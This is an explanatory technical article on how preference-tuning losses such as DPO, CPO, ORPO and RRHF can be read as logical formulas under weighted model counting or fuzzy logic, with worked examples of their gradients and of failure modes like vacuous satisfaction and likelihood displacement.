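# The differentiable logic implicit in preference-tuning losses, and what it predicts about their failures

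## Preference losses and differentiable logic: the background

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust the model's parameters so that it favours the better one. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers adjust the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's behaviour approaches the target. The loss's gradient (its derivatives with respect to the parameters) gives the direction of each step. Many of the losses in use can be read as logical statements about the two answers, smoothed so that they have a gradient. This reading is worth testing because a logical statement can be made true in ways nobody intended, and preference tuning has failures that closely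 resemble this.

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, give an example from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The prompt asks whether drinking brake fluid will kill you. One answer says only that it will not. The other says the same but warns that drinking it can be extremely dangerous and lists vomiting, dizziness, fainting and kidney damage. The answer with the warning is preferred, so it is called the winner and the other the loser. Brake fluid can be lethal, so the winner is still a poor answer, but the label records only that it is better than the loser.

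A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer given the prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. We call the winner's probability w and the loser's l. Pairwise tuning changes the model's parameters so that w rises relative to l. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so developers hope the change carries over to questions about antifreeze or bleach that appear in no pair.

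### From a comparison to a loss

Most preference losses have two parts. A quantity ρ compares the log probabilities of winner and loser, in the simplest case as log w − log l, which is positive when the model already favours the winner. A convex function f then turns ρ into a penalty, usually with the help of a positive constant β. The training objective is the average of f(ρ, β) over all pairs. Richardson and his co-authors list four cases, in which w₀ and l₀ stand for the probabilities that a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, gives to the same two answers:

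| Loss | f(ρ, β) | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(βρ) | log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) |
| IPO | (ρ − 1/(2β))² | log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) |
| SLiC | max(0, β − ρ) | log w − log l |
| RRHF | max(0, −ρ) | log w − log l, length-normalised |

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Length normalisation replaces an answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. The choice of f determines when the loss stops widening the winner's lead. RRHF has no gradient once the winner is ahead, and SLiC has none once the lead reaches β. IPO pulls the lead towards a fixed size and penalises overshooting, while DPO's loss always decreases a little more as the lead widens.

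DPO, direct preference optimization, is the loss from which most of the others descend. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method developers first fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then train the language model to earn a high reward r, minus β times a measure of how far it has drifted from the reference model. The best possible solution to this second step has a closed form: the ideal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

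r = β log(probability under the ideal model / probability under the reference model) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which a person prefers the winner with probability σ(r of the winner − r of the loser). The constant is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that a language model can compute, so one can fit it to the data directly:

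DPO loss = −log σ( β [ log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) ] ).

The method doesn't require training a reward model or sampling answers during training. The constant β still sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model.

At the first step the model equals its reference, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every pair. If β = 0.1 and training raises the winner's log probability by 2 and lowers the loser's by 3, the bracket becomes 5 and the loss falls to 0.474. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, it is also 0.474 if the winner's log probability *falls* by 2 and the loser's by 7, an outcome known as likelihood displacement.

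Each gradient step pushes log w up and log l down with equal coefficients, and scales both by a weight, σ(−βρ), that is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and drops to about 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

DPO-type stages are still common in open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that the Allen Institute for AI trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on 200,000 prompts (about 12,000 of them from safety datasets), then reinforcement learning. In each preference pair, a large model generated the preferred answer and a much smaller one generated the rejected answer, without anyone comparing the two. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, lists SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and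 Liquid AI's LFM2 as other recent users, though he thinks DPO produces solid models rather than the best ones, and that most labs have the resources for methods that can produce better ones. Researchers are also building on the Olmo recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applies it with 150,000 pairs, and *GAW-PO* (2026) tests a new preference loss on about 209,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 data.

### Why anyone relaxes logic

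The other half of the subject comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, usually because a designer knows something that a network may not learn reliably from data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light.

A smaller rule, "if something is a raven, it is black," shows the technical problem. Suppose an image classifier gives "raven" a score of 0.9 and "black" a score of 0.4, and count a score above 0.5 as true. The rule is then false for this image. Raising "black" from 0.4 to 0.41 brings the scores closer to satisfying the rule but doesn't change its truth value. A truth value is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the threshold, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives gradient descent no direction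 for changing the scores. The remedy is a relaxation, which turns the formula into a smooth (or at least mostly smooth) function of the scores.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for the result. Engineers can build the logic into the network as a final layer, so that the outputs obey the rule by construction. They can also put it in the loss, where it acts as a penalty during training but doesn't guarantee that the outputs obey the rule afterwards. Preference losses, read as logic, are an example of the second use.

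Fuzzy logic provides one family of relaxations. It allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" with a t-norm. A t-norm is a commutative, associative function of two numbers that never decreases when either number increases and returns x when applied to x and 1. Three t-norms are relevant here.

| Logic | "x and y" | At x = 0.3, y = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | xy | 0.15 |
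| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 |

All three agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they differ in between. Negation here is 1 − x; others exist, but they don't matter for what follows. Conjunction and negation are enough to express the raven rule, since "if raven then black" means the same as "not both raven and not black". If "raven" scores 0.9 and "black" scores 0.4, then "not black" has the value 0.6, and the rule has the value 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 in product logic, 0.4 in Gödel logic and 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. Taking the negative logarithm of any of these gives a loss. Relaxing the conditional directly, rather than through "and" and "not", can give different values again.

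In product logic, the value of the rule is 1 − r(1 − b), where r is the raven score and b is the black score. The value rises when b rises, but also when r falls, that is, when the classifier stops calling the bird a raven. A conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows, and making it true this way is called vacuous satisfaction. The problem is already present in the truth table, but the relaxation determines how strongly the gradient pushes towards vacuous satisfaction.

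Fuzzy relaxations take little compute, but they break some laws of ordinary logic. For example, "x and x" should equal "x", but at x = 0.5 the product gives 0.25 and Łukasiewicz gives 0. Only Gödel, of the three, gives 0.5. Two ways of writing the same statement can therefore produce different losses, so anyone who claims that a loss "is" a certain formula in fuzzy logic has to specify how the formula is written.

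### Weighted model counting and the semantic loss

Probabilistic logic avoids this by leaving the formulas true or false and putting the probabilities on the truth assignments. The most important formula for preference losses is "if the loser is valid, so is the winner". Richardson et al. treat "the winner is valid" and "the loser is valid" as two propositions and weight them with the model's probabilities for the winner and loser, w and l. They suggest thinking of an answer as "valid" when its probability exceeds some threshold, though their results do not depend on this interpretation.

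Let w = 0.3 and l = 0.5, so the model has the pair in the wrong order. Two propositions have four possible truth assignments. The weight of each is a product, with w or 1 − w for the winner and l or 1 − l for the loser:

| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight | "If loser, then winner" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | true |
| true | false | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | true |
| false | true | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | false |
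| false | false | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | true |

The weighted model count is the sum of the weights in the rows where the formula is true, which here is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.65. In general it is 1 − l(1 − w). More than half of the 0.65 comes from the bottom row, where neither answer is valid and the formula holds vacuously.

The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the count, here −log 0.65 ≈ 0.43. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain the count as the chance that a formula is satisfied when each proposition's truth value is drawn at random with the probability the network gives it. They also prove that the semantic loss is the only loss that satisfies a short list of intuitive assumptions. Because the count depends only on which rows make a formula true, equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss.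 For example, "x and x" at x = 0.5 has a count of 0.5, the same as x alone.

The table doubles in size with every new proposition, and for large formulas the sum can take a lot of computation even when it is organised cleverly. Derkinderen and colleagues give this as a reason why some researchers use fuzzy logic instead. It hardly matters for preference losses. DPO involves four probabilities (winner and loser, each under the model and under the reference), so its table has sixteen rows.

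Multiplying the weights in the table treats the propositions as independent, which is questionable when they are about a language model's answers. If "valid" meant "the model gives this answer", the top row would be impossible, since a model gives one answer at a time. Validity therefore has to be a looser notion, and the probability of producing an answer is at best a stand-in for it.

An answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If l is this small, the count 1 − l(1 − w) is almost exactly 1, so the formula holds vacuously before training begins and the semantic loss has almost no gradient. With length normalisation, the same answer scores 0.5 and the formula no longer holds vacuously. Richardson and colleagues used length normalisation in all their training runs, to make the losses comparable and because earlier work had found that it helps.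 Their formal translation covers losses with and without normalisation, so it does not distinguish between them, although the choice can determine whether the loss trains anything.

### Running the translation backwards

Neurosymbolic researchers normally start with a formula and compile it into a loss. In preference tuning, DPO and its relatives already work reasonably well, but their inventors did not derive them from logic, so we have to work backward from the loss to the formula.

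For any formula that is neither always true nor always false, the weighted model count equals σ(log(count of the formula / count of its negation)). The semantic loss is therefore −log σ of a log ratio, the same form as the DPO loss with β = 1. This makes it possible to find the logic in a given loss by looking for a formula whose ratio of counts matches the ratio inside ρ.

The obvious formula for a preference, "if the loser is valid, so is the winner", does not reproduce the simplest preference loss, −log σ(log w − log l). When w = 0.3 and l = 0.5, the rows of the truth table that satisfy the formula have a weighted count of 0.65 and those that violate it 0.35, a ratio of about 1.86. The preference loss uses the ratio w/l = 0.6 instead. On this misordered pair the semantic loss is therefore 0.43 and the preference loss 0.98, which correspond to probabilities on opposite sides of one half.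 Either the formula is wrong, or it needs a conditioning constraint (a second formula that removes some rows from the count), or the semantics should be fuzzy. The remaining question is which formula, under which semantics, gives a loss that is already in use.

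## The formulas recovered from DPO and its variants

Richardson and colleagues (ICML 2025) answer that question with a mechanical procedure they call decompilation. They prove that compiling its output returns the original loss exactly.

W stands for "the winner is valid" and L for "the loser is valid". Their weights are w and l, as before.

### From a fraction to a pair of formulas

The procedure first writes the loss as −log σ(log(top/bottom)), where top and bottom are expressions built from the model's probabilities. It leaves out β. It also leaves out the cross-entropy term (the ordinary imitation loss on the winner) that the published versions of CPO and ORPO include, so the recovered formulas describe only the comparative part of those methods.

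The simplest preference loss, −log σ(log w − log l), is the comparative part of CPO, contrastive preference optimization, which came out of work on machine translation. Its top is w and its bottom is l. Other losses have longer expressions, and four rules turn these into logic:

| In the loss | In the logic |
| --- | --- |
| the probability of an answer, such as w | "the answer is valid", such as W |
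| 1 − P | not P |
| P × Q | P and Q |
| P + Q | P or Q |

The rules apply to the top and the bottom separately, and they work only on expressions that meet two conditions. First, no probability may appear twice in one product, because w² would become "W and W", whose count is w, not w². Second, no truth assignment may make two terms of a sum true together, because the count of "W or L" is w + l − wl, not w + l. The expression wl + (1 − l) meets the second condition, because "W and L" and "not L" can't both hold. When an expression meets both conditions, the translated formula's weighted model count equals the original expression.

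DPOP, a variant of DPO with an extra term that keeps the winner's probability high relative to the reference model, fails the first condition because its ratio contains w² even in simplified form. Richardson and colleagues avoid this by adding a copy of W with the same weight, so that w² becomes "W and copy of W". The arithmetic then works, but the two propositions concern the same answer under the same model, and it is hard to see what it would mean for one to be true and the other false.

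### Why one formula cannot express CPO

In the ordinary semantic loss, the bottom formula is the negation of the top one. CPO has W on top and L on the bottom, and L is not the negation of W. Richardson and colleagues check all sixteen truth functions of two propositions and show that no formula paired with its negation gives the same ratio, w/l (their Proposition 1).

Setting w and l both to 1 also shows this quickly. The ratio w/l is then 1, so the formula and its negation would each need a count of one half. But all the weight is on the single row where both answers are valid. Any formula is either true or false in that row, so its count is 1 or 0.

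The proof assumes that each probability in the loss becomes one proposition and that the formula uses no others. Without this assumption, one could encode CPO as a single proposition with weight w/(w + l). Its semantic loss would be exactly CPO's, but the weight would contain the whole comparison between w and l, so the formula would explain nothing.

Philosophers who wrote about the logic of preference in the 1960s, among them Richard Jeffrey and Nicholas Rescher, already modelled a preference as a comparison between the scores of two formulas. Richardson and colleagues keep the two formulas but repackage them as what they call a preference structure, which has three parts:

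- a core formula P;
- a conditioning constraint C, which selects the rows to count;
- an additive constraint A, which picks out rows that the loss counts on both sides of the fraction.

The numerator is the count of "(P or A) and C", and the denominator is the count of "(not P or A) and C".

Any two formulas fit this mould (Proposition 2). Call them T for the top and B for the bottom, and set

P = "if B then T", C = "T or B", A = "T and B".

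Checking each kind of row confirms this. If only T holds, P is true and the row goes on the top. If only B holds, P is false and the row goes on the bottom. Rows where both hold satisfy A and go on both the top and the bottom, and C excludes rows where neither holds.

If A is never true, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of P given C. If C is also always true, the loss reduces to the plain semantic loss.

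The construction always produces "if B then T", so finding a conditional in a preference loss is less informative than it sounds. Even cross-entropy on the winner becomes "if not W then W", which is equivalent to W. The informative parts are what the conditional simplifies to and which rows the constraints keep.

### ORPO worked through

ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities. An answer with probability P has odds P/(1 − P), and the loss is

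−log σ( log [ (w/(1 − w)) / (l/(1 − l)) ] ).

Clearing the inner fractions gives a numerator of w(1 − l) and a denominator of l(1 − w). Each is a single product with no repeated probability, so the rules apply. The numerator becomes "W and not L", and the denominator becomes "L and not W".

The construction then gives the core formula "if L and not W, then W and not L". Because the "then" part contradicts the "if" part, the formula is false exactly when the loser is valid and the winner is not. "If L then W" is false in exactly the same case, so the core formula simplifies to "if the loser is valid, so is the winner".

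The conditioning constraint is "W and not L, or L and not W", meaning that exactly one of the two answers is valid. The additive constraint A requires both "W and not L" and "L and not W", which contradict each other, so A is always false and drops out. The ORPO loss is therefore the negative log probability of "if the loser is valid, so is the winner", given that exactly one of them is valid.

For the misordered pair with w = 0.3 and l = 0.5, the two rows that remain have weights 0.15 and 0.35. The conditional probability is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3 and the loss is 1.20. The original formula gives the same probability, since the odds are 0.43 and 1, their ratio is 0.43, and σ(log 0.43) = 0.3.

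### Which rows each loss counts

CPO has the same core formula as ORPO, but its conditioning constraint is the weaker "W or L", which requires at least one answer to be valid. Its additive constraint is "W and L". The table compares both with two other losses. Richardson and colleagues obtain the first, unCPO, by removing the constraints from CPO, which leaves the plain semantic loss of "if L then W". The second is a common baseline that adds an unlikelihood term to cross-entropy. Its formula is "W and not L", and its loss is −log w − log(1 − l), which rewards a probable winner and separately penalises a probable loser.

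| Winner valid | Loser valid | Weight | CPO | ORPO | unCPO | Cross-entropy plus unlikelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | wl | top and bottom | – | top | bottom |
| true | false | w(1 − l) | top | top | top | top |
| false | true | (1 − w)l | bottom | bottom | bottom | bottom |
| false | false | (1 − w)(1 − l) | – | – | top | bottom |
| Loss at w = 0.3, l = 0.5 | | | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 1.90 |
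| Loss at w = 0.003, l = 0.005 | | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 5.81 |

All four losses put "only the winner" on top and "only the loser" on the bottom. They differ in how they treat the rows where both answers are valid or neither is.

CPO counts "both valid" in both the top and the bottom, which restores the simple ratio, since the top sums to wl + w(1 − l) = w and the bottom to wl + (1 − w)l = l. This double counting also means that CPO is not quite a conditional probability, so Richardson (2025) marks it as only approximately one in the keynote slides *Understanding the Logic of Generative AI through Logic*. For the misordered pair, the true conditional probability of "if L then W", given that at least one answer is valid, would be 0.30/0.65 = 0.46, compared with CPO's 0.375.

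In the last line of the table, both probabilities shrink a hundredfold and the model still prefers the loser. Nearly all the weight moves to "neither valid". unCPO has that row on top, so its formula is satisfied vacuously and its loss almost vanishes. (In small training runs, unCPO did push both probabilities down.) The baseline has the row on the bottom, so its loss triples. CPO leaves the row out, and its loss doesn't change. Leaving the row out neither rewards nor penalizes moving weight there, so CPO's formula allows likelihood displacement but doesn't predict it. ORPO's loss falls slightly, towards CPO's, because odds are nearly equal to probabilities when the probabilities are small.

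### Stricter and weaker losses

One formula entails another if the second is true in every row where the first is true. For example, "W and not L" entails "if L then W". Richardson and colleagues extend this to losses. One loss entails another if every row on the first's top is also on the second's top, and every row on the second's bottom is also on the first's bottom. The first loss is stricter because fewer rows count in its favour and more count against it.

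If one loss entails a second, the first is at least as large as the second for every model and every dataset (Proposition 3). The first loss's top count can't be larger and its bottom count can't be smaller, so its ratio can't be larger, and −log σ falls as the ratio grows. The same argument works for any penalty that never increases with the ratio. IPO's penalty increases when the ratio overshoots, so the ordering doesn't carry over to IPO.

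CPO and ORPO both entail unCPO, and their losses are strictly higher than unCPO's (Proposition 4). The baseline entails both. CPO and ORPO don't entail each other, and either loss can be larger. For the misordered pair, ORPO's loss is 1.20 and CPO's is 0.98, but if the probabilities are swapped, so that w = 0.5 and l = 0.3, ORPO's is 0.36 and CPO's is 0.47. CPO counts the "both valid" row on both sides of its ratio, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and makes its loss less sensitive than ORPO's to both good and bad orderings.

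Richardson and colleagues enumerate every loss that lies between the baseline and unCPO in this order. There are sixteen, since each loss can treat "both valid" in four ways and "neither valid" in four ways, with the other two rows fixed. They draw the result as a lattice, but it also fits in a grid. The labels are theirs, with CEUnl for the baseline and CE for cross-entropy on the winner:

| | Both valid: bottom | Both valid: left out | Both valid: top and bottom | Both valid: top |
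| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Neither valid: bottom** | CEUnl | l3 | sCE | CE |
| **Neither valid: left out** | cUNL | ORPO | CPO | cCPO |
| **Neither valid: top and bottom** | l20 | qfUNL | l5 | bCE |
| **Neither valid: top** | fUNL | cfUNL | l14 | unCPO |

The strictest loss is at the top left and the weakest at the bottom right. Losses get weaker to the right and downwards, except that "left out" and "top and bottom" are incomparable, which is why CPO and ORPO are too. A model that brings CEUnl close to zero also brings the other fifteen losses close to zero, but a low unCPO loss doesn't guarantee that the others are low.

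Only four of the sixteen were in use before: CEUnl, CE, ORPO and CPO. None of them puts "neither valid" on top. Their designers worked by trial or from quite different theory, yet they all avoided the treatment that rewards vacuous satisfaction outright. Four examples are not many, but the pattern is at least what one would expect from the logical reading.

The grid also shows that losses with the same core formula can behave differently. The nine losses in the lower right block, everything outside the first row and first column, all have the core "if L then W". They include CPO, which neither rewards nor penalizes a joint fall in both probabilities, and unCPO, which rewards one. This difference comes entirely from the constraints. Richardson and colleagues remark that established preference losses are much more constrained than the losses that neurosymbolic researchers usually build with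 semantic loss, and they conjecture that the most promising alternatives to CPO and ORPO are among the sixteen losses in the grid.

### What DPO requires

DPO also involves the reference model, so it needs two more propositions: W₀, "the winner is valid under the reference model", and L₀, "the loser is valid under the reference model". Their weights are w₀ and l₀. Rearranging DPO's difference of log ratios gives

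log [ (w × l₀) / (l × w₀) ].

The top translates to "W and L₀" and the bottom to "L and W₀". The core formula is therefore "if L and W₀, then W and L₀". Read as it stands, this seems to require something of the reference model, which is frozen. Splitting the "then" part in two, and turning one half around, gives two conditions that constrain the model in training:

- If the winner is valid under the reference model and the loser is valid under the tuned model, then the winner must be valid under the tuned model too.
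- If the winner is valid under the reference model and the loser is not, then the loser must not be valid under the tuned model.

In the brake fluid example, suppose the starting model accepts the answer with the warning. If it also accepts the bare "it will not kill you", the tuned model may keep accepting that bare answer as long as it accepts the one with the warning. If the starting model rejects the bare answer, the tuned model must reject it too.

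Both conditions begin with "if the winner is valid under the reference model". When it isn't, the core formula places no constraint on the trained model, even though this is where the starting model most needs correcting. DPO still trains on such pairs, but a small increase in the winner's probability can lower its loss substantially. Suppose the reference model gives the winner probability w₀ = 0.01 and the loser l₀ = 0.5, and training doubles the winner's probability to 0.02 without changing the loser's. With β = 1, DPO's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41, although the loser is still 25 times as probable as the winner. CPO's loss for the same probabilities is 3.26.

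The conditioning constraint is harder to make sense of. It is "L and W₀, or W and L₀", and it keeps only seven of the sixteen rows. It discards the row where the winner is valid and the loser invalid under both models. A developer would presumably regard that as the ideal outcome, but in DPO it counts neither for nor against the tuned model. The same behaviour by the tuned model would count in its favour if the reference model had accepted only the loser.

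Richardson and colleagues admit that DPO's conditioning constraints are "hard to justify from first principles". They add that, because of these constraints, no entailment connects DPO to cross-entropy or the unlikelihood baseline. In his keynote slides Richardson calls the semantics "peculiar", but argues that the logic makes sense because DPO's ratio grows when the "if" part becomes less probable or the "then" part more probable. The ratio does behave this way, but that doesn't explain why those seven rows are the ones to count. The derivation from reinforcement learning gives a reason for dividing by the reference probabilities, but that reason concerns rewards and has no obvious counterpart among truth assignments.

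DPO adds a reference model to CPO by subtracting log(w₀/l₀) inside the σ, and the same change can be made to any loss without a reference model. It adds W₀ to the "if" part of the loss's core formula and L₀ to the "then" part (Proposition 5). Applying it to ORPO yields a new loss whose core formula simplifies to "if L and W₀, then W", which is only the first of DPO's two conditions. Applying it to cross-entropy yields "if W₀, then W", meaning that whenever the winner is valid under the reference model, it must be valid under the tuned one.

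SimPO has no reference model, but it requires the winner to lead by a fixed margin γ. Richardson and colleagues treat this margin as a hypothetical reference model that makes the winner e^γ times as probable as the loser, which gives SimPO the same structure as DPO. This construction fails if the data contain three answers to one prompt, with A preferred to B, B to C and A to C. The first two preferences require the hypothetical model to make A e^(2γ) times as probable as C, but the third requires a factor of e^γ.

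The recovered structures exactly reproduce CPO, ORPO, DPO, SimPO and the baselines when the outer function is DPO's −log σ (Theorem 1). Replacing that function with a squared penalty turns DPO's structure into IPO, and replacing it with a hinge turns CPO's into SLiC (Theorem 2). RRHF has the same core formula as CPO but needs a different semantics, a fuzzy logic. Because DPO and IPO are logically identical, any difference in how they fail has to come from the shape of the penalty, which the formula does not describe.

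### How many losses there are

Each row of a truth table can go on the top, on the bottom, on both or on neither. With n propositions there are 2^n rows, so there are 4^(2^n) possible losses for a given outer function. Two propositions give 4⁴ = 256 losses, and DPO's four give 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion.

The figure is an upper bound, and many of the losses it counts are useless. Of the 256 losses with two propositions, 46 have an empty top, an empty bottom or the same rows on both. The remaining 210 form pairs in which swapping the top and bottom of one loss gives the other, which rewards what the first punishes. The narrow band of sixteen is a more useful result than the count in the billions, because its members are ordered and there is a reason to look there.

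### Earlier and later work

Richardson and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2019) and Giannini and colleagues (2020) with earlier work deriving formulas from standard losses, mainly cross-entropy. Under the product t-norm, the formula for cross-entropy is one long conjunction over the training data, "the first label is correct and the second label is correct", and so on. Product logic multiplies the probabilities, and the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of −log p terms, which is cross-entropy. Weighted model counting gives the same result because the formula is a plain conjunction of different propositions. The two approaches give different results once a formula contains a conditional.

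In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) extend the method from training to evaluation. They use propositions about single next tokens to measure how far a pretrained model satisfies formulas such as "if a golden retriever is a dog, then a golden retriever is a mammal". They also define the informativeness of a formula as −log₂ of the share of truth assignments that satisfy it. "If L then W", the core formula that CPO and ORPO share, is true in three of the four rows of its truth table, so it carries 0.415 bits. "W and not L" is true in one row and carries 2 bits. The core formula is therefore weak on its own, and a model can satisfy it largely by chance. ORPO's constraint raises the figure to 1 bit, because it leaves two rows and the formula is true in one of them.

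Their experiments show that the count of a conditional can be misleading. The smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 270 million parameters, beat chance on 79.7% of the conditionals about categories, while the largest, with 12 billion, beat chance on only 45.2%. The larger models gave more probability to the specific category ("dog") and less to the general one ("mammal"), which lowers the count. The paper warns against concluding that larger models reason worse.

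This later paper also revises what the weights mean. A language model divides its probability among competing continuations, so an acceptable token can have a probability well below 1%. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply a token's odds by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible at that point, about 53 in one of their examples, to estimate the probability that the token is valid. They don't apply this to preference losses, where raw probabilities only have to provide a useful training signal. Applying it with the same factor for both answers would leave ORPO unchanged, because the factor cancels in a ratio of odds, but it would turn CPO into a different loss.

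## How each fuzzy logic distributes the gradient

CPO and ORPO share the core formula "if the loser is valid, so is the winner" and differ in which rows of the truth table they count. A fuzzy logic gives the formula a truth value directly, without counting rows, so the main remaining choice is the function that represents "if … then". When the model ranks the loser above the winner, the gradients of some of these functions raise the winner's probability, some lower the loser's, and some do both.

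### Five relaxations of one conditional

An S-implication is one of the two standard ways to build a fuzzy conditional from a t-norm. It treats "if L then W" as "not L, or W". The t-norm determines the fuzzy "or", because "x or y" is equivalent to "not (not x and not y)". The fuzzy "or" is x + y − xy in product logic, max(x, y) in Gödel logic and min(1, x + y) in Łukasiewicz logic. Substituting 1 − l for x and w for y gives the truth value of the conditional.

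An R-implication is the largest truth value b that, combined with l by the t-norm, does not exceed w. In product logic, l × b ≤ w gives b = w/l, capped at 1. In Gödel logic, min(l, b) ≤ w holds for every b when l ≤ w, so the conditional is 1; otherwise it is w. In Łukasiewicz logic, l + b − 1 ≤ w gives b = 1 − l + w, capped at 1. This is also the Łukasiewicz S-implication, so the three t-norms produce five conditionals.

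The table applies the fuzzy logics to the earlier misordered pair, with w = 0.3 and l = 0.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the truth value, and the last two columns give its gradient with respect to log w and log l. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative entry means a step raises that answer's probability.

| Relaxation | Truth value of "if L then W" | At w = 0.3, l = 0.5 | Gradient, log w | Gradient, log l |
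| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goguen (product, R) | min(1, w/l) | 0.6 | −1 | +1 |
| Reichenbach (product, S) | 1 − l + lw | 0.65 | −0.23 | +0.54 |
| Łukasiewicz (R and S) | min(1, 1 − l + w) | 0.8 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| Gödel (R) | 1 if l ≤ w, else w | 0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| Kleene–Dienes (Gödel, S) | max(1 − l, w) | 0.5 | 0 | +1 |

The names of these conditionals vary between papers. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) uses the five names above. A longer study by the same researchers labels the last one "Gödel (Kleene-Dienes)", and some papers call it just "Gödel". On this pair, the Gödel R-implication moves only the winner and Kleene–Dienes moves only the loser. A paper that reports results for "Gödel logic" therefore has to specify which conditional it used.

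The Gödel loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the winner, −log w, while the model prefers the loser, and 0 otherwise, so it drops abruptly when w reaches l. The Kleene–Dienes loss is the smaller of −log w and −log(1 − l). It lowers l when w + l is below 1 and raises w when w + l is above 1. The unlikelihood baseline adds the same two terms, so it always does both.

The other three logics push the log probabilities of both answers, but only Goguen pushes them equally. Łukasiewicz pushes each log probability in proportion to the probability itself, and only while l exceeds w, so the loser always gets the larger push. Under Reichenbach, the push on the loser is (1 − w)/w times the push on the winner, regardless of l. This ratio grows as the winner becomes less probable, from 2.3 at w = 0.3 to 332 at w = 0.003, so more of the gradient goes into suppressing the loser.

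The sum of the two gradients in each row shows how the loss changes when both log probabilities fall by the same small amount. If the sum is positive, the loss decreases, so the relaxation rewards moving towards vacuous satisfaction. The sum is +1 for Kleene–Dienes, +0.31 for Reichenbach and +0.25 for Łukasiewicz. It is 0 for Goguen, so a joint fall leaves the loss unchanged, as it does in CPO. It is −1 for Gödel, so a joint fall increases the loss.

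If both probabilities shrink a hundredfold, to 0.003 and 0.005, the Kleene–Dienes, Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz truth values all rise above 0.99. None of their gradients exceeds about 0.005, so these relaxations provide almost no training signal for answers with very small probabilities. Goguen's truth value stays at 0.6, and its gradients don't change. Gödel's loss rises from 1.20 to 5.81.

The relaxations also differ in when their gradients become zero. Every R-implication has the value 1 once l ≤ w, so Goguen, Łukasiewicz and Gödel have no gradient on a pair that the model already orders correctly, however small the margin. Reichenbach and Kleene–Dienes still have one. If we swap the two probabilities, so that w = 0.5 and l = 0.3, the gradients are −0.18 and +0.18 for Reichenbach and 0 and +0.43 for Kleene–Dienes.

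### RRHF as a Goguen loss

One row of the table is a preference loss already in use. Richardson and colleagues show this in an appendix with a short derivation. The negative logarithm is a decreasing function, so it turns a minimum into a maximum:

−log min(1, w/l) = max(0, −log(w/l)) = max(0, −(log w − log l)).

The right-hand side is max(0, −ρ), the perceptron loss of RRHF, with w and l length-normalised. RRHF is therefore the formula "if L then W" in product logic with an R-implication. It needs neither a conditioning constraint nor an additive constraint, and the fuzzy version of the translation procedure omits both by default.

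Richardson and colleagues see the reappearance of the same core formula as further support for their representation. The support is modest, because four other relaxations of the formula produce four other losses, and the formula gives no reason to choose the Goguen relaxation.

RRHF is also similar to CPO, which suggests that the fuzzy and probabilistic readings are closer than they look. With β = 1, the comparative part of CPO equals log(1 + l/w), a smoothed version of RRHF's max(0, log(l/w)). The two differ by at most log 2, when w = l. CPO is therefore exactly a weighted model count with constraints, and approximately a Goguen conditional without constraints. The smoothing explains why CPO continues to widen the gap once w exceeds l, while RRHF does not.

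SLiC with margin β also fits. Let C be a proposition with the constant truth value e^(−β). Under Goguen, "if L then W and C" has the value min(1, e^(−β) w/l), and its negative logarithm is max(0, β − ρ).

The derivation extends to the reference model. DPO's core formula is "if L and W₀, then W and L₀", and product logic with the Goguen conditional gives it the truth value min(1, (w × l₀)/(l × w₀)). The negative logarithm is

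max(0, −[ log(w/w₀) − log(l/l₀) ]),

a perceptron version of DPO. It has a practical problem that the original lacks. At the first step the bracket is 0, so every pair sits exactly on the edge of the flat region. Software commonly takes the slope at such an edge to be 0, in which case training never starts. DPO's own loss has a slope of β/2 there.

### Where the fuzzy value and the weighted model count agree

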